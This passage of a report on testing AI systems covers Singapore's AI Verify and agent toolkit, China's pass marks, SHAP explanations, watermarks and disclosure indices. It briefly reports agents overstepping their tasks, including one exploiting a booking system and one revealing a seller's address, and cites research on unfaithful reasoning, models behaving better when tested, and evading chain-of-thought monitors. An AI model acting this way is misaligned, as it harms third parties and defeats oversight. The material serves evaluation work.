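Here p is the score, n is the number of prompts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.95 and n = 200, the interval is centred on 0.942 with a margin of 0.031. The chatbot's true rate of safe answers could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%, so the bank can't say with confidence whether it meets the threshold.

With 200 prompts, the whole confidence interval lies above 95% only if the chatbot gives at least 197 safe answers (98.5%), and below 95% only if it gives 183 or fewer (91.5%). Any score in between is inconclusive. With the 1,600 prompts in Litmus, 1,538 safe answers (96.1%) would be enough to put the whole interval above 95%.

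IMDA recommends confidence intervals and repeated runs, but testers need to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Running the same 200 prompts ten times shows how much the chatbot's answers vary, but not how it would handle other prompts. If it gave the same answers every time, an interval based on the ten runs would have zero width, even though the bank had tried only 200 questions.

The Wilson interval is also limited because it treats the prompts as a random sample of what customers will ask. Usually somebody has chosen the prompts, and no formula can correct for prompts that were chosen badly.

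#### Reading the failures

IMDA also tells companies to read the answers that failed. Two chatbots can both score 99% even if one fails by joking about rival banks and the other by encouraging suicidal customers to harm themselves. Breaking the results down by topic helps, since a good average can hide one subject on which the chatbot is nearly always wrong. Some failures are marking errors by the judge, which the bank should correct before it changes the chatbot.

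### What a question set leaves out

A fixed set of questions can cover the failures its makers thought of, but it is likely to miss rare ones. Detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. IMDA's guide mistakenly gives the number as roughly 10,000, which would provide only about a 63% chance (1 − 0.9999^10,000) of seeing at least one failure. If a system passes a test of 50 prompts without a single failure, its true failure rate could still be almost 6%.

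Red teaming, in which people or software try to make a system misbehave, is a better way to find unusual failures. Attackers can adapt to each reply and build up to a harmful request over a long conversation, which most question sets don't allow. But the results are harder to compare. If a team breaks the chatbot in 30 of 100 attempts, that doesn't show that 30% of customers will get a bad answer, and a more skilful team might have managed 60.

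#### Leaked questions

Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If that text includes a published test and its answers, a model may remember the answers instead of working them out, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 70% of the questions on a subject, but has memorised the answers to 30% of the test. It will get all of those right, along with 70% of the rest, and score 79%. Its result will look the same as that of a model that can work out 79% of the answers.

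Open publication therefore makes a test less useful over time, even though it lets outsiders examine the test for errors. As a compromise, MLCommons, the industry consortium behind AILuminate, has published 1,200 of its prompts and supplies the full set of 24,000 on request. Our bank could compare its chatbot's score on published questions with its score on new ones of similar difficulty. A much lower score on the new questions would be a warning sign.

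Companies can also spoil a test even if the questions never leak. IMDA advises them to repeat the same tests after changing an application, which makes it easy to see whether the new version is better. But if the bank rewrites its system prompt after every failure until all 200 answers pass, it has mostly shown that it can fix those 200 answers. It should hold back some questions for the final test.

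#### Local knowledge

An English test needs more than translation to suit another country. RabakBench, a test from GovTech, includes a conversation in Singaporean slang about selling illegal vapes in a railway station toilet. A filter trained on American English might not flag it. Laws also differ, and a chatbot in Thailand may have to avoid mocking the monarchy.

In late 2024, IMDA and Humane Intelligence asked experts from nine Asian countries to define the stereotypes common in their own cultures and look for them in language models. The experts found cultural bias both in everyday use and when the models were deliberately provoked. Gender bias was the most common, often in situations involving women and caregiving. This is good evidence that the problem exists across the region, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter stereotypes, because the experts were looking for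 them.

### Testing real applications in Singapore

IMDA based much of its guide on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which it and the AI Verify Foundation ran in the spring of 2025. The pilot matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore, and almost all the applications tested were already in use, mostly with people checking their output, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*.

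Three of the tests show how much the method depends on the application:

| Application | Tester | What the tester did |
|---|---|---|
| Tookitaki's assistant, which summarises money-laundering alerts | Resaro | Compared facts in the summaries with the original data on 400 samples: 200 in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 with deliberate errors or gaps |
| CheckMate, a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that checks facts and scams | Advai | Tried 300 prompts from one public set of attacks and 100 from another, then wrote 386 of its own |
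| Changi Airport's customer chatbot | PRISM Eval | Used software that rewrote its attacks in response to the chatbot's replies, with a model as the judge |

The CheckMate test is the best example of why custom questions are needed. The public question sets gave Advai a quick overview, but Advai had to write its own prompts, with doctored content and scam-like wording, to look for weaknesses specific to a WhatsApp service. IMDA's accounts of these tests describe the methods but give no scores. They are useful to other testers, but an airport passenger can't use them to judge how reliable the chatbot is.

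The Singapore Economic Development Board's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that the organisers concluded human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. This finding weighs against relying on government-issued software alone to certify AI. Participants also wanted more automation and industry standards on what to test and how, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025).

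In July 2025, the pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Regulators may observe the tests unless the company objects, but they aren't expected to say whether the application complies with their rules.

### China's numerical pass marks

China has set national pass marks, which Singapore avoided doing. The marks are in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China that took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers generative AI services for the public, especially those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and supports the government's system for registering such services.

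The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern politics and public order, starting with incitement to subvert state power. Nine are kinds of discrimination, including by gender, age and ethnicity. Five are commercial, such as revealing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to sensitive services such as medical information.

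| What the tester checks | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% in each check |
| The model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| The model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The main bank must have at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each of the others. These minimums total 1,130, so the provider can choose which risks the other 870 questions cover. The provider must update the banks at least once a month, which should make leaked questions less useful. For training data, people check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be free of illegal or "unhealthy" content.

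The pair of refusal tests is a good idea, because a model can't pass both by refusing everything or by refusing nothing. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a provider can't simply make its model avoid politics. The model has to discuss these subjects within the state's limits. A high score therefore partly measures political obedience, and it would be a mistake to read it as a general safety rating.

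The 90% pass mark is also less strict than it looks. A model that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time would still reach 90% in about one in six random samples of 1,000 questions. More importantly, the pass mark applies to all the risks combined. Suppose the bank has 2,000 questions, 50 of them on gender discrimination, and the tester draws 1,000 in proportion to each risk's share of the bank, so that 25 are on gender. A model could give a sexist answer to all 25 and still score 97.5% if its other answers were acceptable. If it failed every question on four risks of that size, it would score 90% and still pass.

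Accuracy has no pass mark. The tester checks only whether the provider's technical documents include measures to improve it. The 90% rule is in the main text of the standard, while the sample sizes and refusal rates come from an appendix of reference methods.

Providers build the question banks and can run the tests themselves. The standard also serves as a reference for government departments and outside testers. It suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. The formal assessment could therefore include questions already used to improve the model.

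The standard contains no figures on how real services have scored, so readers can't tell from it whether 90% is a demanding target or one that every provider meets easily. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter requirements, given the fierce competition and how quickly companies release new models.

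### Testing what an agent does

Testing a chatbot means testing its answers, but an AI agent also uses other software to book, buy, send or delete things, and it can behave badly even when the result looks good. In *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, Chee (2026) describes two cases. A person in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class, and it found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. Another agent, handling an online sale in Canada, gave the buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without telling the seller.

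A test that checked only whether the user got into the class, or whether the buyer and seller arranged to meet, could have counted both as successes. In *Opening keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, Teo said that tests of agents need to cover the intermediate steps as well as the output.

IMDA announced a separate Starter Kit for agents on 14 October 2026, after consulting government agencies and more than 20 companies that use or test agents. Testers examine which tools the agent used, what information it opened, what it decided along the way, whether it stayed within its permissions, and whether the safeguards worked. AsiaOne reports that the process has four steps: identifying the risks, designing the tests, analysing the results and activity logs, and continuing to monitor and retest.

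Suppose our bank has an agent that updates customers' addresses. It is easy to check whether the new address is right, but harder to check the agent's conduct, because there may be several proper ways to do the job. The bank can write rules, such as "never open another customer's record", and use software to search the log for violations. But a person or a model still has to judge whether the agent should have asked the customer for confirmation in an unusual case, which brings back the problems with both kinds of judge.

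Long tasks also require higher accuracy at each step. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step task without error only 82% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. Logs miss anything the agent does through unrecorded channels. Some models also behave better when they detect a test.

### A proposed international method

Singapore has also proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. IMDA and the government's enterprise agency, EnterpriseSG, announced the proposal in *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) on 20 April, at the start of a meeting of the international committee on AI standards. The stated aim is to make test results easier to reproduce and compare.

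That would be an improvement, since a common method could require companies to publish their questions, judges and numbers of runs along with the score. But a standard for methods doesn't have to set the questions or the pass mark. The announcement mentions neither, so two banks' scores could still be as hard to compare as their AI Verify reports.

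## Checking explanations and transparency

Suppose our bank's model turns down a loan application and the applicant asks why. The bank has to find out what in her application drove the prediction (explainability) and tell her something true and useful about it (transparency). A bank can manage either without the other. Its data scientists may understand the model well while its letters mention only "a range of factors", or it may send every customer a clear, friendly letter that gives the wrong reason.

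### Sharing out a prediction

AI Verify's toolkit offers three explainability methods and usually uses SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP is based on Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction for one applicant and the average prediction. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes that only one way of dividing this difference satisfies a certain set of desirable properties, including that the shares add up to exactly the difference.

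Suppose the model uses only income and employment record, and the test data contain equal numbers of four kinds of applicant. The model predicts these chances of repayment:

| | Unbroken record | Career break |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 90% | 60% |
| Low income | 80% | 10% |

The average is 60%. An applicant with a low income and a career break gets 10%, so SHAP must divide the 50-point drop between the two inputs.

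If her income is revealed first, the figure falls 15 points to 45%, the average for low earners. Revealing the career break then lowers it another 35 points, to 10%. If the career break is revealed first, the figure falls 25 points to 35%, the average for applicants with a break, and revealing her income lowers it by the remaining 25. SHAP averages each factor's effect over the two orders.

| | Income | Employment record |
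|---|---|---|
| Income revealed first | −15 | −35 |
| Record revealed first | −25 | −25 |
| SHAP value | −20 | −30 |

The eight inputs in AI Verify's sample report can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so software uses shortcuts or tries a sample of the combinations.

According to AI Verify Foundation's *SHAP Toolbox*, the toolkit draws a bar chart of average SHAP values for the report. These averages have to ignore plus and minus signs. In the example, each input raises some applicants' predictions and lowers others', so its signed values add up to zero across the four kinds of applicant. Without the signs, the averages are 15 points for income and 25 for employment record, so employment record comes first.

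### Reading the ranking

The ranking is useful when it reveals something unexpected. In the sample report, race ranked above home ownership, so an auditor would know where to look next. But the bar chart leaves out the direction of each effect, so a reader can't tell whether the model penalises or rewards career breaks.

SHAP values also don't show what would happen if an input changed. Our applicant's career break has a value of −30, yet an unbroken record would have raised her score from 10% to 80%. With a high income and the same career break, she would have scored 60%. If the bank lends to anyone above 50%, either change would have got her the loan. A clerk who added 30 points back to her 10% would get 40% and wrongly tell her that the career break made no difference to the decision.

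The size of the values also depends on the comparison group. Measured against applicants with high incomes and unbroken records, who all score 90%, her income counts for −30 and her career break for −50. Both sets of figures are correct, so a report needs to state which group the software used.

A low SHAP ranking for gender does not show that the model treats women fairly, because career breaks can act as a proxy for gender. SHAP also produces a complete chart for a model that predicts no better than chance, since it describes what the model does and doesn't measure whether its predictions are correct.

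Like AI Verify's other technical tests, this one has no pass mark. For the other explainability check, a company that chooses a harder-to-explain model is expected to write down its reasons, the risks and the trade-offs. Both checks are worth doing, but a bank can complete them without anyone deciding whether the reasons behind its model's decisions are acceptable.

### Two correct explanations that disagree

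The bank's other applicant with a career break has a high income. The model gives her 60%, which is the average. SHAP assigns +20 points to her income and −20 to her career break, so by this measure the two inputs matter equally. Another method changes one input at a time. Without her high income she would lose 50 points, while without the career break she would gain only 30, so by this measure income matters more. Both calculations are correct, and their results differ because the methods measure different things.

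This happens with real models too. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six explanation methods on data that included the COMPAS and German credit sets described earlier. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, how those inputs ranked, and even whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had run into this problem at work, and few had a principled way to resolve the disagreements.

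The other two methods that AI Verify Foundation lists for the toolkit, partial dependence and accumulated local effects, can also produce quite different curves when inputs are closely related. Partial dependence sets one input to a given value for everyone and averages the predictions, which may mean scoring imaginary 20-year-olds with 30 years of steady employment. Accumulated local effects avoid most such cases by making small changes among applicants who already have similar values. A company can publish whichever result it prefers, so an auditor should ask for the results of all three methods.

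Researchers have also shown that a model's owner can make explanations of this kind misleading, which matters when the owner runs the test.

### When a language model gives its reasons

AI Verify's explainability test doesn't cover chatbots, but a company can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer and will usually get a fluent reason. Researchers test whether such reasons are faithful, meaning that they reflect what drove the answer, by adding something to the prompt that shouldn't matter. They check whether the addition changes the answer and then look for any mention of it in the stated reasoning.

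In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, and their accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave other reasons for the wrong answer.

Later models write out long reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by slipping hints into the questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages may no longer hold, but a tester can repeat the method on any model whose reasoning is visible.

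In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found that a model's written working is much more likely to reveal what the model is doing when the task is hard enough to require that working. A model doesn't need written working to use a hint that gives away the answer or to act on a prejudice triggered by a name on a CV, so its working is less likely to reveal either.

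A model's explanation of its decision can hide bias. If the bank's recruitment assistant rejects Michelle and shortlists Daniel, whose CV is identical except for the name, it may cite his "stronger leadership experience". Reading the reasons can reveal prejudice that the model states, but blameless reasons are weak evidence that there is none. Submitting the same CV under two names is a better test because it doesn't rely on the model's explanation.

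### Thirteen transparency checks

These are the 13 transparency checks in the 2025 edition of the *AI Verify Testing Framework* and the evidence that a company can offer for each:

| What the company does | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Writes a policy on communicating with consumers | The internal policy |
| Tells stakeholders that it uses AI | Correspondence |
| Labels AI content or adds disclaimers (generative AI only) | Correspondence; interviews, questionnaires or observed sessions |
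| Tells people which factors led to a decision and that it was automated | Correspondence |
| Consults end users early in development | Correspondence |
| Reports accuracy, limitations and risks publicly | A model card, system card or report |
| Explains the intended use | Correspondence, such as a model card |
| Follows data protection law | An internal policy requiring it |
| Publishes a privacy policy | The policy or correspondence |
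| Has a process for telling users about incidents | An internal communication plan |
| Has a process for people to report harm, with protection for whistleblowers | Internal documentation |
| Publishes general information about its use of AI | A web page, for example |
| Publishes model or system cards where the public interest warrants it | The published card |

(A model card is a short document on what a model is for, how well it works and where it fails. A system card does the same for a whole application.)

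The checks cover the right subjects, and a company that did all 13 conscientiously would be more open than most. But four of them need only internal documents, which the public may never see. The incident check requires only a plan, so a bank with a plan can answer "yes" even if it had an incident last year and told nobody. The number of checks also varies, since the foundation's web version of the *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists 15 for transparency and only one for explainability.

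The check on decision factors matters most to someone refused a loan. The framework's example of a good explanation is "You are being shown this product because you bought this item." The bank could pass by telling everyone it refuses that "your income and employment history contributed to this decision", although this wouldn't tell our applicant that either a higher income or an unbroken employment record would have been enough. None of the 13 checks requires the bank to compare its letters with the results of its own explainability test.

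Only the check on labels includes a way to find out what people understand, through optional interviews and recorded test sessions. That check applies only to generative AI, so the framework offers no way to test whether a refused applicant understood the letter.

Looking at what each kind of evidence requires, transparency falls into three parts.

| How far software can check it | Aspect | Example at the bank |
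|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely | Presence, format, machine-readable marks | The letter mentions AI, and the privacy policy is online |
| Partly | Completeness, consistency | The model card covers limitations, and its accuracy figure matches the test report |
| Only with people | Truth, usefulness, understanding | The stated reason is the real one, and the applicant can follow it and act on it |

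Software could, for example, compare the reason given in each decision letter with the input that had the largest SHAP value. This would be a valuable check that the two are consistent, but it would not show that the reason is true, because another method might have ranked a different input first.

### Marks that a machine can read

Checks for labels on AI-made content should be the easiest to automate. Since August 2026, the EU has required providers to mark this content so that machines can detect it. For *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 popular image generators before the requirement applied. They made at least two images with each generator, including one of "A PhD student" and one obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's.

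A program then searched each file for three kinds of machine-readable mark. The simplest is metadata, text stored alongside the picture, such as the name of the tool that made it. An invisible watermark is a pattern hidden in the pixels. A fingerprint is a code computed from the image, which can later be looked up in a database. The program also checked for signed records under C2PA, an industry standard for tracing where content came from. The researchers read each provider's documentation and looked for visible labels themselves.

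| | Present | Partial | None found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable mark | 14 | 5 | 31 |
| Visible label on the deepfake | 4 | 5 | 41 |

"Partial" means that only some images carried the mark, or that the label was optional or disappeared when the user paid. The study's headline figures are 38% for adequate marks and 8% for adequate labels, but the first figure includes partial cases and the second doesn't. Without them, 28% of the systems had adequate marks. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their images, but only two of the ten added a visible label.

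A failed search doesn't prove that an image has no mark, because the program could find a watermark only if its detector was public. Meta, for instance, said that it used an invisible watermark but didn't share the detector. A mark that the program does find may also be lost later. Twelve systems used metadata, which social media platforms often strip out when someone shares a picture.

Even so, checking the output can reveal problems that documentation doesn't show. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes an automated compliance check of a system that wrote 3,500 marketing items a day. The system's model card disclosed that it was generative, but the items carried no machine-readable mark, which a check that accepted the card as evidence would have missed.

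#### Watermarks in text

Text has no pixels to alter and loses its metadata when copied, so providers mark it by using a secret key to nudge the model's choice among acceptable words. A detector with the same key counts how often the favoured choices occur. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that Google has marked text from Gemini this way since 2024, and that Anthropic does so for every Claude model released after 2 August 2026. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI would do the same for ChatGPT in the EU, and that the company's own tests showed editing could weaken the mark.

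A simplified model from Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, shows how much. The detector scores each token (a word or part of one) as 0 or 1. Unmarked text averages 0.5, and marked text averages somewhat more. To keep false alarms at or below a rate α in a text of n tokens, the detector reports a watermark only if the average is above:

threshold = 0.5 + √( ln(1/α) / 2n )

At a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.607 for 200 tokens, the length above which the EU's voluntary code of practice requires its signatories to watermark text.

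Each token's score depends on that token and the few before it (four in Google's method). If a user replaces a share δ of the tokens at random, a token keeps its signal only if it and the four before it are all unchanged, which has a probability of (1 − δ)⁵. Suppose unedited watermarked text has an average score of 0.70.

| Tokens replaced | Average score | Rough chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
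| None | 0.70 | Over 99% |
| 10% | 0.62 | 60% |
| 20% | 0.57 | 12% |

An employee who tidies up a short AI-written letter could therefore erase most of the evidence without meaning to. The evidence survives editing better in longer texts. Real detectors combine more information than this, so the figures illustrate the problem and don't measure any product. Delbianco and colleagues want detectors to return "inconclusive" as well as "supported" and "not supported", which seems right for a test that can be this uncertain.

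Watermarks are even harder to detect in text that leaves the model little choice, such as computer code. Nemecek and colleagues ran the published version of Google's watermarking method on two open models and found that detection in code was close to chance. In prose, the watermark affected quality no more than changing the random seed did. They could not test Gemini or Claude because no public tool does so.

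A watermark test doesn't reliably show who wrote a text. Claude's watermark can appear in a letter that a person wrote and the model only corrected, and text with no detectable watermark may come from another company's model or have lost its mark. Detectors that look for a typical AI style instead of a watermark are a poor substitute because they have made many more mistakes on English written by non-native speakers than on English written by native speakers.

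#### Who can read the mark

The public mostly can't use these marks yet. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reported in December that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist formerly at OpenAI, was "disappointed" at the lack of effective detection tools for the public. The code of practice lets providers restrict access to text detectors while results remain unreliable, as long as verified experts can use them. One reason to restrict access is that a student wrongly accused of cheating could suffer real harm.

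Separate keys also make checking harder. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines 100 companies that each run the same open model with their own key. A reader who wants to check a post might have to query 100 detectors. The code calls for detectors to work together by February 2027.

Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls the result of hidden watermarking "Machine-Only Transparency", because someone who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. This is a fair criticism of a hidden mark on its own. The mark can still help people if a platform reads it and displays a label, but then somebody has to check the label too.

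### Scoring what companies disclose

Checking that a disclosure is complete is harder than checking that it exists, because somebody has to decide what a complete one contains. The most thorough attempt covers companies that build large general-purpose models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scores 13 of these companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth a point. Of these indicators, 34 cover the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and effects.

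The indicators are specific. A company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even one as vague as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it deliberately trained the model to have. Two researchers score each indicator separately and discuss any disagreement, and the company can then challenge the result. The scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. Two people awarding points at random, at the same low rate, would have agreed on a little over half, so the criteria are fairly clear.

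IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest score so far, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power, usage and effects on the economy. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so it is hard to judge the contamination described in the previous section.

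| Edition | Average | Top score | Source of the information | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' search, 10 companies | Original 100 |
| 2024 | 58 | 85 | Reports from 14 companies | Original 100 |
| 2025 | 41 | 95 | Reports from 7 companies, researchers' search for 6 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* presents the fall from 58 as a decline, while noting that the criteria changed. That change makes the averages a poor guide to the trend. The rise in 2024 is also hard to interpret, because the researchers had begun asking companies for reports, so the 2023 and 2024 scores came from different procedures. Companies used these reports to publish facts they had not released before, which was a real gain in openness. The best evidence of decline is that companies stopped disclosing particular facts. For example,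 AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score was among the highest.

The index has other weaknesses as a measure of transparency:

- It rewards effort. Talking to the researchers raised companies' scores by almost ten points on average, so a company with a busy legal department may look more secretive than it is.
- Every indicator counts equally. An organisation chart earns as much as an evaluation of the model's risks.
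- A company can earn a point by disclosing that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier who has it. This is reasonable for a single company, but the public still doesn't get the information.
- The researchers score what a company discloses and generally have no way to confirm that it is true.

The ranking omits ten other companies that the researchers contacted, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, because they declined or didn't reply. One of them objected that this kind of transparency doesn't suit companies that sell to businesses, but the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

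#### Sending an agent to look

Wan and colleagues also built an AI agent to search public documents for information about the six companies that supplied no report. On average, the agent missed information that people had found for eight indicators per company, and found information that people had missed for 13. It did best on facts scattered across many web pages and worst on facts that required close reading of a few long documents.

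The agent also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so the researchers had to check everything. It ran on a 2025 model, and a current one would probably do better. The experiment supports using software to search for disclosures and people to decide whether those disclosures answer the question. A bank's auditor could do the same, using an agent to look for contradictions between the model card, the privacy policy and the letters to customers.

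### Language models as compliance graders

Some researchers want to automate the judgement too. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models grade compliance documents. They had a model write 120 extracts from the technical documentation of fictional high-risk systems, in areas such as hiring, exam supervision and credit scoring. Some extracts contained breaches of the EU's AI Act. Six people with legal training, including students and qualified lawyers, rated the extracts from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant), with three people rating each one.

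Ten language models then did the same. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median rating on 113 of the 120 extracts. Its agreement with the median was 0.863, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.651 on a similar scale, a level Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions.

These two figures don't show that the model was more reliable than the lawyers, because they use different formulas and compare different things. A median hides individual disagreements. For one extract on credit scoring, the experts gave ratings of 1, 5 and 5. A model that answered 5 would match the median exactly, although one of the three experts thought the system very probably broke the law.

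Some of the models were much too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini gave a higher rating than the experts on 54% of the extracts and a lower one on 2%. Telling another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical reduced its leniency, but its ratings then matched the experts' less well overall. A company that could choose its own grader would have an incentive to pick a lenient one.

The test provides little direct evidence about transparency, because the five articles it covers concern risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Its documents are short and invented, although the experts found them plausible. Real assessments involve interviews and follow-up questions, which are impossible with a written extract. Marino and colleagues also warn that developers might tailor their documents to the grader.

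The *Governance-as-Code* study used a more hands-on method and reports that its automated checks reproduced all 12 findings from manual audits of two systems. Checking one of them, a chatbot, took 18 hours instead of 72. Savings like that could make regular checks affordable for small companies. But two systems are a small sample, and the manual audits may have missed problems too. For our bank, a model grader could help by listing missing sections and contradictions before a person reads the file, but it can't verify from the file alone that the bank did what it wrote.

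### Transparent to whom

The 13 AI Verify checks mix documents for customers, regulators and the bank's own staff. IEEE 7001, a standard for autonomous systems from the international engineers' association, separates the audiences. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which defines five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal disputes. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. For users, the levels are roughly these:

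| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information on how the system works, with examples of what it will do |
| 2 | The same in an interactive form, such as a simulation |
| 3 | On request, a short explanation of what the system has just done |
| 4 | On request, an explanation of what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs |

An assessor gives a system one level for each group, and a designer can use the same scales to set targets in advance. Separate levels are better than a single score because a bank might keep excellent logs for investigators but tell its customers almost nothing. Level 4 would have suited our refused applicant because she could have asked what the model would do if her income were higher.

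The levels describe what kind of information a system offers. A tester can confirm level 3 by pressing a button and seeing whether an explanation appears, but needs other tests to check whether that explanation is faithful. A higher level isn't always better for the reader, since a plain leaflet may help an anxious customer more than a simulation.

To learn whether people understand, the bank has to ask them. It could give its refusal letter to 100 recent applicants and then put three questions to each. These results are invented:

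| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Did a person or a computer make the decision? | 88 |
| What was the main reason? | 46 |
| How can you challenge it? | 31 |

Even with these results, the letter could satisfy every relevant AI Verify check. The test is cheap enough to repeat after each redraft, and the figure of 46 has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the bank could detect a large improvement. It should recruit people with weak English or little experience of banks, who may be the most likely to misread the letter. Participants in a study probably read more carefully than someone receiving bad news at home.

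People can feel that they understand an explanation and still get it wrong, so asking them whether the letter was clear would be easier but wouldn't show whether they understood it. A harder but more revealing question is whether this applicant would have got the loan with a higher income and the same career break. The bank can check the answers by running its model again with those details. Answers to the question about the main reason are harder to mark, because the bank's own methods give two different answers for the high earner with a career break.

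## Measuring energy use and environmental effect

AI Verify relies on documents to check a bank chatbot's electricity use, even though the bank could read it from a meter. It also relies on documents to check whether applicants understood a letter, which the bank can learn only by asking them. The *AI Verify Testing Framework* has one environmental check, under its eleventh principle, which calls for evidence of "consideration and measurement" of the system's impact. The evidence "may include" energy, waste and water consumption. The check specifies no unit, method or limit, and the framework suggests using interviews and impact studies to carry it out.

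The check is supposed to support a much more demanding outcome, in which the company ensures that developing the system has "beneficial outcomes for the environment". Our bank could hardly claim that, because a loan model uses electricity and probably does nothing for the environment. The bank could still answer "yes" to the check by filing meeting minutes and some electricity bills.

### From electricity to carbon

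The bank could measure the electricity each request or training run uses, the carbon emissions from generating it, the water used, and the impact of making the hardware. Only the electricity is easy to meter. Carbon and water figures usually come from multiplying electricity use by a conversion factor, and hardware figures come from studies of manufacturing.

The most established formula is Software Carbon Intensity (SCI), set out in the *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* from the Green Software Foundation, an industry consortium. ISO's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification* (2024) made the method an international standard.

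SCI = ((E × I) + M) / R

- E is the electricity that the software uses, in kilowatt-hours (kWh), including that of machines reserved for it but standing idle.
- I is the carbon intensity of the local grid, in grams per kWh. "Carbon" here covers all greenhouse gases, converted to the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide.
- M is the software's share of the emissions from making and disposing of the hardware, in grams.
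- R is the unit of work, such as a request, a user or a training run.

Suppose the bank's chatbot uses 0.3 kWh per 1,000 requests, its share of the hardware emissions is 20 g, and R is a batch of 1,000 requests.

| | Carbon-heavy grid | Clean grid |
|---|---|---|
| Grid intensity (I) | 400 g per kWh | 50 g per kWh |
| Electricity (E × I) | 120 g | 15 g |
| Hardware (M) | 20 g | 20 g |
| SCI per 1,000 requests | 140 g | 35 g |

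The same model scores four times better on the cleaner grid. This is reasonable for a measure of emissions, but the score therefore can't show whether the bank chose an efficient model.

The hardware figure, M, depends on assumptions about the server's emissions and lifespan. If making and disposing of a server causes 1,000 kg of emissions and the bank expects to keep it for four years, the hardware accounts for about 28.5 g an hour. A chatbot that reserves 70% of the server and answers 1,000 requests an hour is therefore assigned the 20 g in the table. If the bank assumed six years instead, M would fall to 13 g. On the clean grid, hardware makes up more than half of the score, so most of that score is an estimate that can't be checked with a meter. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), a French developer's study of its own model, warns that nobody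 has yet compiled a reliable inventory of the impacts of making GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing.

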